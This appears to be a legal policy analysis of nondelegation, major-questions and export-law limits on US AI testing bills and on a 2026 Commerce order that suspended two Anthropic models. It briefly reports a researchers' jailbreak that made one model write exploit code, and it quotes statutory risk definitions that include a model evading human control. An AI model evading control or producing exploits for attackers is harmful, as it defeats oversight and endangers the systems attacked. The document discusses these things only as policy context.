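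The statute told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read to mean enough to fund the program and no more. But almost any sum could be sufficient for a large enough program, so the majority also looked for limits on the program itself. It found that the statute lists the beneficiaries and requires a subsidized service to be essential, affordable and already in wide use.

In dissent, Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, would have required the statute to set a tax rate or perhaps a cap. He thought the statute's criteria did little to limit the FCC because it could trade them off against one another. Kagan replied that his rule would let Congress authorize the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion, because any numeric cap would satisfy it. This dispute matters little for AI testing because a testing requirement is not a tax. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would charge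 large developers a registration fee "sufficient" to cover administrative costs, the same word used in the statute the Court had just upheld.

Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that he saw less need for a stricter test because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and, under the major questions doctrine, require clear authorization for the most consequential rules. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, also gives these changes as the likely reason the old test survived. Kavanaugh added that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security. The government would cite that passage to defend AI testing, although no other justice joined his opinion and a rule for domestic software companies is not obviously a national security measure. He also doubted some delegations to independent agencies, but those doubts would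 not affect the Departments of Energy and Commerce, which answer to the president.

After this ruling, a statute probably gives an agency enough guidance if a judge can identify the statute's goal, name something the agency may not do, and check the agency's decision against the text. Congress does not have to set numbers or make every hard choice itself.

### What guides the Energy Secretary

Senate bill S. 2938 would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. It lists the incidents whose likelihood the program must measure. It also requires testers to try to get around a model's safeguards with techniques at least as strong as those they expect in the real world, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for future regulation. Some of its terms are vague, but none is vaguer than "public interest," a standard the Supreme Court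 has upheld.

The Secretary's formal power under S. 2938 is also modest, because the test results do not determine whether a developer may release its model. Officials who design the tests decide what to measure. Under a licensing law, they would also decide how much risk is acceptable, so they would need more guidance from Congress. A court might still uphold a licensing law that told them only to approve "safe" models, but a developer would have a stronger argument against it.

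The department may request only "necessary" material, and a court could treat that word as a ceiling, as the majority treated "sufficient." Developers could answer that the program's tasks are too broad for the word to impose any real limit. The U.S. Supreme Court criticized such arguments, saying that the challengers read the statute "extravagantly, the better to create a constitutional problem." A judge would probably limit requests to what the tests and the recommendations based on them require.

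Developers have a better argument if "participate" means waiting until officials finish testing, because nothing in the bill would then guide the Secretary in deciding when a model can be released. In *Panama Refining*, the Supreme Court struck down the president's power over oil shipments for a similar reason. A court could avoid the problem by holding that a developer participates by enrolling and answering requests, as the Court read the law in *Gundy* narrowly to save it.

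A law that survives a nondelegation challenge can still be too vague to regulate speech. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court held that a city could not refuse parade permits on grounds such as "public welfare" and "good order." The nondelegation doctrine allows Congress to give an agency similarly broad standards for regulating broadcasting. If releasing a model's weights is speech, S. 2938 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge over vague standards than to a nondelegation challenge.

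### Changing the definition by joint resolution

Under S. 2938, the Secretary may propose a new definition of the AI systems the bill covers, replacing the threshold of 10^26 operations. The new definition takes effect only after the Secretary submits it to Congress and "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law." Both chambers must pass the resolution, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

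These steps matter because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. The statute let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision, and the House did so by a resolution that never went to the Senate or the president. The Supreme Court held this "legislative veto" unconstitutional because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

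The clause in S. 2938 on the Secretary's definition avoids a problem under *Chadha* because the joint resolution it requires goes through the same steps as any other law. If the bill had instead let the definition take effect unless one chamber objected, that chamber's objection would have been invalid. The clause gives Congress no new power, since Congress can already amend its own definition, but in practice it has experts prepare the amendment.

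The clause also solves a nondelegation problem. S. 2938 has no criteria for a new definition, so the Secretary could propose to cover every chatbot or only models with certain abilities. If the Secretary could put such a proposal into effect alone, a court might well compare the bill to the law in *Panama Refining*. But Congress must adopt the proposal, so the Secretary only gives advice.

Requiring a resolution from Congress slows updates to the definition. If a better training method let developers build an equally capable model with 10^25 operations, that model would fall outside the bill until Congress passed the resolution, even if the Secretary proposed a new definition the next day. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and does not exempt the resolution from a Senate filibuster, which usually takes 60 votes to end. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,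 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate. Even if they all supported the resolution, they would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. The resolution would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

Congress could get a faster result by letting the definition take effect after, say, 60 days unless a joint resolution of disapproval became law. This would also satisfy *Chadha*, because blocking the definition would require a new law. But the Secretary would then be making a binding rule, so the statute would have to include the criteria that S. 2938 lacks.

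### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department more to decide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. She published an outline on November 19, but the full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This analysis therefore uses the July text.

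Its central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." Developers meet this standard if their precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The department would apply the standard when licensing the private organizations that assess the largest developers, and those organizations would apply it in their assessments.

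The Act defines the risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must materially contribute to that harm by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes information already available in much the same form from other sources.

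The FRONTIER Act does not define benefits. Suppose a model would provide $200 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A specialized model with the same risk and $5 billion in benefits fails. The first model could also fail if existing models already provide $195 billion of its benefits, because it would then add only $5 billion. The Act does not specify whether to subtract those existing benefits, whether the developer's profits count, or how to compare money with lives.

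The best precedent for a challenger is a separate opinion by Justice William Rehnquist in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a case about workers' exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The statute told officials to protect workers "to the extent feasible." Rehnquist would have struck that provision down because Congress had let an official make the hardest choice, which was how much money to spend to save lives. Developers could argue that the FRONTIER Act does the same for AI.

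But no other justice joined his opinion, and Congress made more of the choice itself in the Act than in the benzene law. The Act tells officials which harms to consider, directs them to weigh those harms by probability, and requires that a model's benefits exceed its risks. The majority in *Consumers' Research* also said that the Constitution allows Congress to let an agency balance a statute's goals. Courts would probably uphold the standard, although two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

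### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size:

- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

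The department may raise any of these figures by regulation but may not lower them. It must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account inflation, training costs and advances in efficiency. It must review the figures at least every two years, and an increase cannot take effect until at least 180 days after final publication.

The one-way rule makes a nondelegation challenge very difficult. Congress has set the limits of the Act's coverage, so no official can impose it on a company Congress left out. A developer the department released from its duties would have no reason to sue, and one that remained covered could complain only that the department should have released it too.

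The department would still be changing numbers that Congress wrote into a statute. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items and tax benefits after signing them, because this amounted to amending statutes without a vote. A competitor could make a similar argument against an increase, but it would probably fail. The FRONTIER Act requires the department to follow Congress's criteria as conditions change, whereas the Court thought the president in *Clinton* was replacing Congress's policy with his own.

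The drawback is that the compute threshold will most likely become too high, because smaller models become more dangerous as training becomes more efficient. The department must take efficiency into account, but if it finds that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations now present catastrophic risk, it can only ask Congress for a new law. Officials might also raise the spending threshold just enough to exempt a favored company. The bill's criteria and ordinary court review offer some protection against that, if someone who is harmed has standing to sue.

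### When private bodies exercise public power

Congress has less freedom to give power to private parties than to agencies. A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with a majority of the miners, set maximum hours for the whole industry. Similar majorities within a district could set its minimum wages. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form," because the companies making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the companies bound by them.

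Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices to a federal agency, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, was a harder case. Congress told it to develop punctuality standards jointly with a federal agency and let an arbitrator settle any disagreement. Freight railroads, which own most of the tracks Amtrak uses, objected that a private company was helping to regulate them. A federal appeals court agreed in 2013, reasoning that the agency could not overrule Amtrak. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose, because the government controls its board and owns most of its stock.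 In 2018, the appeals court struck down the arbitration clause but left the rest of the law in force, because without arbitration Amtrak could not impose standards that the agency opposed.

The private company in *Consumers' Research* resembled the coal boards in *Adkins*. The company could not make policy, anyone who disagreed with it could ask the FCC for a fresh decision, and its projections had no effect until the FCC approved them. The challengers objected that the FCC almost always approved them, but the majority replied that the rate of approval is legally irrelevant as long as approval is required. The majority also rejected the Fifth Circuit's idea that two valid delegations can add up to an invalid one. A developer therefore could not combine a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act's risk standard with a weak objection to its private evaluators.

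### What independent verification organizations decide

The FRONTIER Act requires each very large developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the department has licensed, to assess its safety practices. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, argues that competing evaluators can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. The table shows how the Act divides the work.

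| Decision | What the organization does | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Proposes them when applying for a license | Refuse or revoke the license |
| Adequacy of the developer's precautions | Reports its findings at least every six months | Order another assessment |
| Access to records and systems | Requests what is reasonably necessary | Sue a developer that refuses |
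| Corrective action | Recommends changes and judges the response | Order an assessment of whether the developer made them |
| Suspending a model | Refers an imminent danger within 72 hours | Decide whether to issue an emergency order |

Unlike the agency in *Adkins*, which approved or rejected each price, the department does not approve or reject each report, and a developer that disputes a finding cannot appeal to the department. A challenger would emphasize these gaps. But a finding does not by itself stop a release or impose a fine. The developer must publish the finding, with some redactions, and this could be costly. But a company that sells shares to the public must also publish its accountants' audit. Neither the evaluator nor the accountants govern the company they examine in the way the coal producers in *Carter Coal* governed other producers.

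The verification organizations' power to request records is more vulnerable to challenge. A developer that refuses access may owe up to $1,000,000 a day, so a private request can create a legal duty that no official has reviewed. The government would reply that only public officials can sue for the fine and that a judge decides whether the request was reasonable. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a private horse-racing authority could not investigate and punish violations without close federal supervision, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2025 and ordered reconsideration. The verification organizations have a stronger defense than the racing authority because they cannot impose penalties themselves.

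The Act also seems to overlook what happens if an organization refuses a client. A developer's duty to hire an organization begins a year after the department licenses the first one with capacity to accept work, or 90 days after the developer becomes very large, whichever is later. If the only licensed organization turned a developer down, the developer could be fined daily because of a private body's choice. The developer would then have a good private delegation claim unless the department exempted it or a court excused it.

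The self-interest that troubled the Court in *Carter Coal* takes a different form here. Verification organizations must be independent of the AI industry, so they probably would not be regulating their competitors. But the developer chooses and pays its evaluator, which may encourage leniency. The department must also revoke an organization's license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A cautious organization might therefore recommend too many changes to protect itself.

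That would matter much more if developers had to follow the recommendations. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to describe within 14 days what it has done or intends to do to implement them, but does not expressly require it to carry them out. The department must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." Since only verification organizations hold these licenses, the phrase probably refers to their mistakes, though an ambitious official could read it to cover developers too. Fathom wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent, which also suggests that the recommendations are not binding.

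If Congress makes private evaluators' decisions binding, it should require the department to approve each one first. Otherwise a private organization could order a developer to change its model on its own authority, as coal producers could dictate hours to their competitors under the law in *Carter v. Carter Coal*. The approval could be quick, and under *Consumers' Research* it would be valid even if the department almost never disagreed.

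## Whether existing statutes let the executive block or license a model

Congress can give an agency broad discretion over AI testing, but it has not passed a law that does so. Officials who want to hold back a model must therefore rely on a statute written for another purpose, such as export control. A developer can argue that Congress never gave them that power. A customer of Anthropic made that argument in court in June 2026.

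### Two limits on stretching an old statute

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency had usually taken this to mean equipment and methods that an individual plant could use, but in 2015 it relied on the same words to shift the whole industry from coal toward gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court held that the words did not clearly grant so large a power. It gave weight to the fact that the EPA's claim was novel, the provision was obscure, and Congress had repeatedly refused to adopt such a program.

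*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) tested the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs. President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. The Court ruled six to three that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The three dissenters thought the doctrine did not belong in a foreign affairs case. A developer fighting an export order could therefore expect only three justices to apply the doctrine, and would need an argument from the statute's ordinary meaning to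 win the other two votes for a majority.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The ruling applies to small questions as well as large ones. A judge must now decide what the statute means, and may find the agency's view more persuasive if the agency has held it consistently. If Congress has explicitly given the agency discretion, the judge only checks that the agency stayed within it.

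Under either rule, a developer argues that Congress did not give the executive a power, whereas a nondelegation challenge is about whether the Constitution allows Congress to give it. A ruling for the developer under either rule does not make the law unconstitutional, so Congress can respond by passing a clearer statute. It cannot legislate around the First Amendment in this way. Judges often prefer to decide a case on the statute if they can, because Congress can still respond.

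The major questions doctrine would be of little use in challenging S. 2938 itself, since the bill plainly requires developers to participate in testing. *Loper Bright* would matter more, because a judge, not the Department of Energy, would decide whether "participate" means waiting to deploy until the tests end.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, according to the timeline in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though Mondaq (2026) dates Mythos 5 to April. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

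On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for a license before exporting either of two AI models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for willful violations of export law. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

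Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 point out software flaws and in one case write code to exploit a flaw. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Those results are evidence against a claim that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, though they come from the company with the most to gain from them.

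Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the same Act lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

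Export lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the bureau has sent many of them to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. It had never before used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide.

### How access returned

Lutnick eased the order in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude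 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1.

Some accounts differ from the letters. Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, wrote in June that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks. That cannot be right, because the June 26 letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place. S&P Global (2026) describes the final reversal as partial, and Fortune (2026) says the government relaxed the controls. The June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5 limited to selected organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government on adding more, which may be why S&P Global called the reversal partial.

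Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic as conditions of the reversal: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

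### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued over the order on June 23 in federal court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic did not sue. Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving field cannot catch up later.

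Legion LegalTech claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to OpenAI or anyone else, Business Standard reported.

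Legion probably had standing. It had a contract for Fable 5, the order covered its Canadian staff, and Anthropic would almost certainly have restored access if a judge had lifted the order.

Legion dropped its claims within days of the reversal (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7), so the court never ruled and the next plaintiff will have no precedent from the case. Legion might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep suing over his place on the No Fly List after the government had removed him, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back. Lutnick had expressly kept the option of repeating his order. But once its access was restored, Legion had little reason to keep paying for the lawsuit.

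### Whether a prompt and an answer are an export

The Export Control Reform Act covers sending an item (a physical good, software or technology) out of the United States. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreigner within the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

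Model weights fit the Act best, because emailing them to a laboratory in another country would send the technology itself abroad, much as mailing a blueprint would. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government.

Remote access to a model is much harder to fit into the Act. A person in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model stays on its server. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In 2016 the bureau added that potential access to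 technology alone is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

The government could answer that a rival can copy a model's capabilities through distillation, by asking the model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. In response, the Harvard essay draws an analogy to object code. An engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to the source, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export. The analogy is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For them, the better argument is that no copy of the model crosses the border.

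An agency's earlier readings of a statute matter more since *Loper Bright*. Commerce can change its reading, but a judge would ask why the statute now means the opposite of what officials told the industry for years. Courts still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), however, the regulation must be genuinely ambiguous, and a new reading that unfairly surprises the people it binds gets no deference. An order that reversed three published opinions with 90 minutes' notice would be a good example of unfair surprise.

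In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks that power now. The bill is only modest evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, because just one chamber has passed it, years later, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. But the Supreme Court used unenacted bills in a similar way in *West Virginia*.

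The government could avoid the problem by controlling a model's outputs instead. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and they already cover some information about building intrusion software. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably includes a model's answers on such subjects. An answer that teaches a foreigner to build a controlled hacking tool does cross the border, and the user receives it.

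Lutnick restricted two entire models without naming any controlled item that their answers would help make. An order limited to dangerous answers would be easier to defend under the Act, but it would invite a stronger First Amendment claim because officials would be restricting speech by subject. It would also have to let Anthropic keep serving foreigners if its filters worked, so the case would become a dispute about the filters.

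### The countries and the missing steps

Even if access is an export, the order was broader than the provisions behind it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela but not Canada. The government could argue that a Chinese agent can open an account through a Canadian company, and the regulation does cover the risk of diversion. That risk might justify checks on suspicious accounts in many countries, but it hardly justifies cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models when it lost access.

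The statutory provision is the stronger of the two. Its examples of interim controls include informing a company that it needs a license, so Congress expected letters like Lutnick's. But the control must concern a technology that the government has identified as emerging or foundational through an interagency process with a public comment period. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

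Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters do not require the sign-off from other departments that license applications do. This fairly describes how the letters usually work, but it does not answer the members' question about identifying the technology in the first place. The government's best reply is probably that Commerce listed AI among possible emerging technologies in 2018 and asked for comments, although that notice only began the process.

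The major questions doctrine would strengthen these objections somewhat. Commerce was using an export statute to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no connection with a foreign intelligence service. The government would say that a temporary order about two models from one company is not a major question. But in *West Virginia* the Court looked at the size of the power the agency claimed, and a power to decide who may use any American model is very large. The argument is weaker because Congress passed the Act to keep dangerous technology from foreign spies, and three justices have already said that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs.

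An export license is also a poor substitute for a general testing requirement, because a developer that served only Americans would not need one. The order shut down Fable 5 in the United States only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. Mondaq reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, the next order of this kind will block foreigners but not the domestic release.

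The export regulations are harder to apply to open-weight models because they generally do not cover software and technology published for anyone to use. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion, but it fits a publisher of weights much better, since Fable 5's users never received a copy of the model. Because the exclusion comes from a regulation, Commerce can write exceptions to it, as it has for some encryption software and for ready-to-print gun files. An exception for weights would raise again the First Amendment arguments from the encryption cases of the 1990s.

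### Getting a judge to hear the case

A developer with good arguments under the Export Control Reform Act may have trouble getting a court to consider them. The Act exempts nearly everything Commerce does under it from the APA, including the APA's requirement of public comment on new rules and its provisions for suing agencies that exceed their authority. Legion's APA claim would probably have failed for that reason. Legion could have replied that the exemption does not protect an order outside the Act, but a judge would then have had to decide whether the Act authorized the order, the main question in the case, to determine whether the exemption applied.

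Courts can still hear constitutional claims, because they do not assume that Congress meant to block them. But a developer cannot turn a statutory claim into a constitutional one by arguing that an official who exceeds a statute violates the separation of powers. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing a naval shipyard.

The remaining option is an old kind of suit that asks a court to stop an official from acting wholly outside the law. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass. The challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The federal appeals court in Washington applied a similar test to this Act in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), when it ruled against a Chinese textile company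 that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist over forced labor. That ruling would have bound the judge in Legion's case.

The best statutory argument, that hosted access is not an export, may not be the most useful one under this test, because Commerce can call the question close and a challenger cannot win on a close question. The lack of a public comment period is a more promising argument because the Act requires one. An even more promising argument rests on a clause that forbids Commerce to use the Act against items that IEEPA exempts from control, including informational materials. The Harvard essay overlooks this clause when it says the export regulations lack such a limit. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials, and a judge would have had to take seriously the argument that the clause specifically prohibited controlling them.

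Judges may also be reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, and two courts have recently divided over how much to defer to them. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process, citing the government's continued interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons in a parallel case. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

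Both cases concerned what the government itself buys and uses, and officials have more freedom there than in controlling sales to everyone else. A developer with evidence of retaliation could still use Lin's reasoning to challenge an export order, because the Export Control Reform Act does not bar constitutional claims.

Another dispute could settle whether a person who uses a machine from abroad has received an export, which Legion's case left open. *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Commerce adopted an interim rule in November 2026 restricting how people in some countries may use advanced AI chips and servers remotely. The rule concerns hardware and particular countries, so it is closer to an ordinary export control than the June order was, but a court that heard a challenge to it might still have to decide that question. Lau and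 colleagues also report a push to put stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, which would give Congress a chance to answer the question itself.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president broader powers than export law in some respects. After declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes mostly from abroad, the president may block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury uses the Act for most American sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. A president could probably use it to forbid American developers from serving customers in Russia or companies tied to a foreign military, without proving that a chatbot's answer is an export.

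*Learning Resources* would do little to stop such an order. The government lost that case because the Act does not include a power to tax imports, but it does include powers to prevent exports and block transactions. An order against particular foreigners would be an ordinary use of the Act, not a claim to a newly discovered power of the kind that troubled the Court in *Learning Resources* and *West Virginia*.

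The Act would be a much weaker basis for delaying a release to Americans, because an American who subscribes to an American company's chatbot is not dealing in foreign property. Officials could point to foreign investors in the developer, but that argument would let the president control almost any large company in the country, so a court would probably demand clear authorization. A requirement to test every model before release would fail for the same reason. The Harvard essay also finds a 2019 executive order under IEEPA on communications technology a bad fit for keeping American products in the country, because the order was meant to keep foreign adversaries' products out.

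The exemption for informational materials is the other main obstacle. Congress forbade presidents to use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of information, directly or indirectly, whatever its format. The statute gives publications, films, photographs and news feeds as examples. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA, and federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban because it would have stopped Americans and foreigners from exchanging videos. President Biden withdrew the order before an appeals court ruled on the issue. Congress later passed a separate law requiring TikTok to be sold or shut down, which the Supreme Court upheld in *TikTok v. Garland*.

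A chatbot's answer looks much like the information the exemption protects. The government could reply that Treasury's rules apply the exemption only to works that already exist, and a model generates its answer after the customer asks. A court might find that distinction artificial, since a news agency also writes its reports after a newspaper has subscribed. The exemption also excludes information that the government controls for national security under an export law that Congress repealed in 2018, and Commerce would argue that controls under the current Act count too. But if a letter to one company could create such a control, officials could cancel the exemption at will.

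An open-weight publisher could argue more simply that its file already exists and that it gives the file away to anyone, like a book. The publisher would still have to persuade the judge that a file of numbers for running a program is informational, which raises the same dispute over whether weights communicate anything.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure the military got the steel and equipment it needed. Most of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it. Under Title I, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense. Another provision lets officials demand reports and inspect records, both to administer the Act and to study whether American industry can meet the country's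 defense needs.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act's reporting power in October 2023. His executive order on AI told companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that S. 2938 later adopted. They had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of any red-team tests. They did not have to run the tests, wait for a response or hold back a model. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final and before any court had considered whether the Act allowed the reporting requirement.

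A narrower version of that requirement might well survive. The Defense Production Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, and the military uses advanced models, so the government has a plausible reason to ask who can build them and how well they work. A challenger would argue that Congress wanted officials to study industrial capacity, not the safety of a product for the public. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that issue without deferring to Commerce. Questions about computing capacity, security and military usefulness would be easiest to defend, while questions about bias or effects on jobs would be hard to connect with defense. Unlike the Export Control Reform Act, the Defense Production Act does not bar ordinary APA review, so a developer could get to court more easily.

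The government might also use its power over contracts to obtain early access. It could order testing time on a new model and require the developer to fill that order first. Such an order is closer to a participation requirement than anything else in existing law, though the government would have to pay, and a developer could object that it does not yet sell the model to anyone. But a priority order would not stop the developer from releasing the model to the public immediately after giving evaluators their access.

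To stop the release, officials would have to use the Act's allocation power. The Act bars the president from using that power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the market. Weights are not scarce, because a developer can copy them at almost no cost and the Pentagon's copy works just as well however many other people have one. Computing power is scarce, so the government could more plausibly order a data center to run defense work before commercial work. That might slow a hosted model's launch, but the effect would be the same whether or not the model was dangerous.

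A claim that the 1950 Act lets officials license AI models would also be a strong candidate for the major questions doctrine. The provision is old, nobody has used it this way, and the power would cover a whole industry. Foreign affairs arguments would help the government less than they do under the export laws, because it would be regulating what American companies sell to other Americans.

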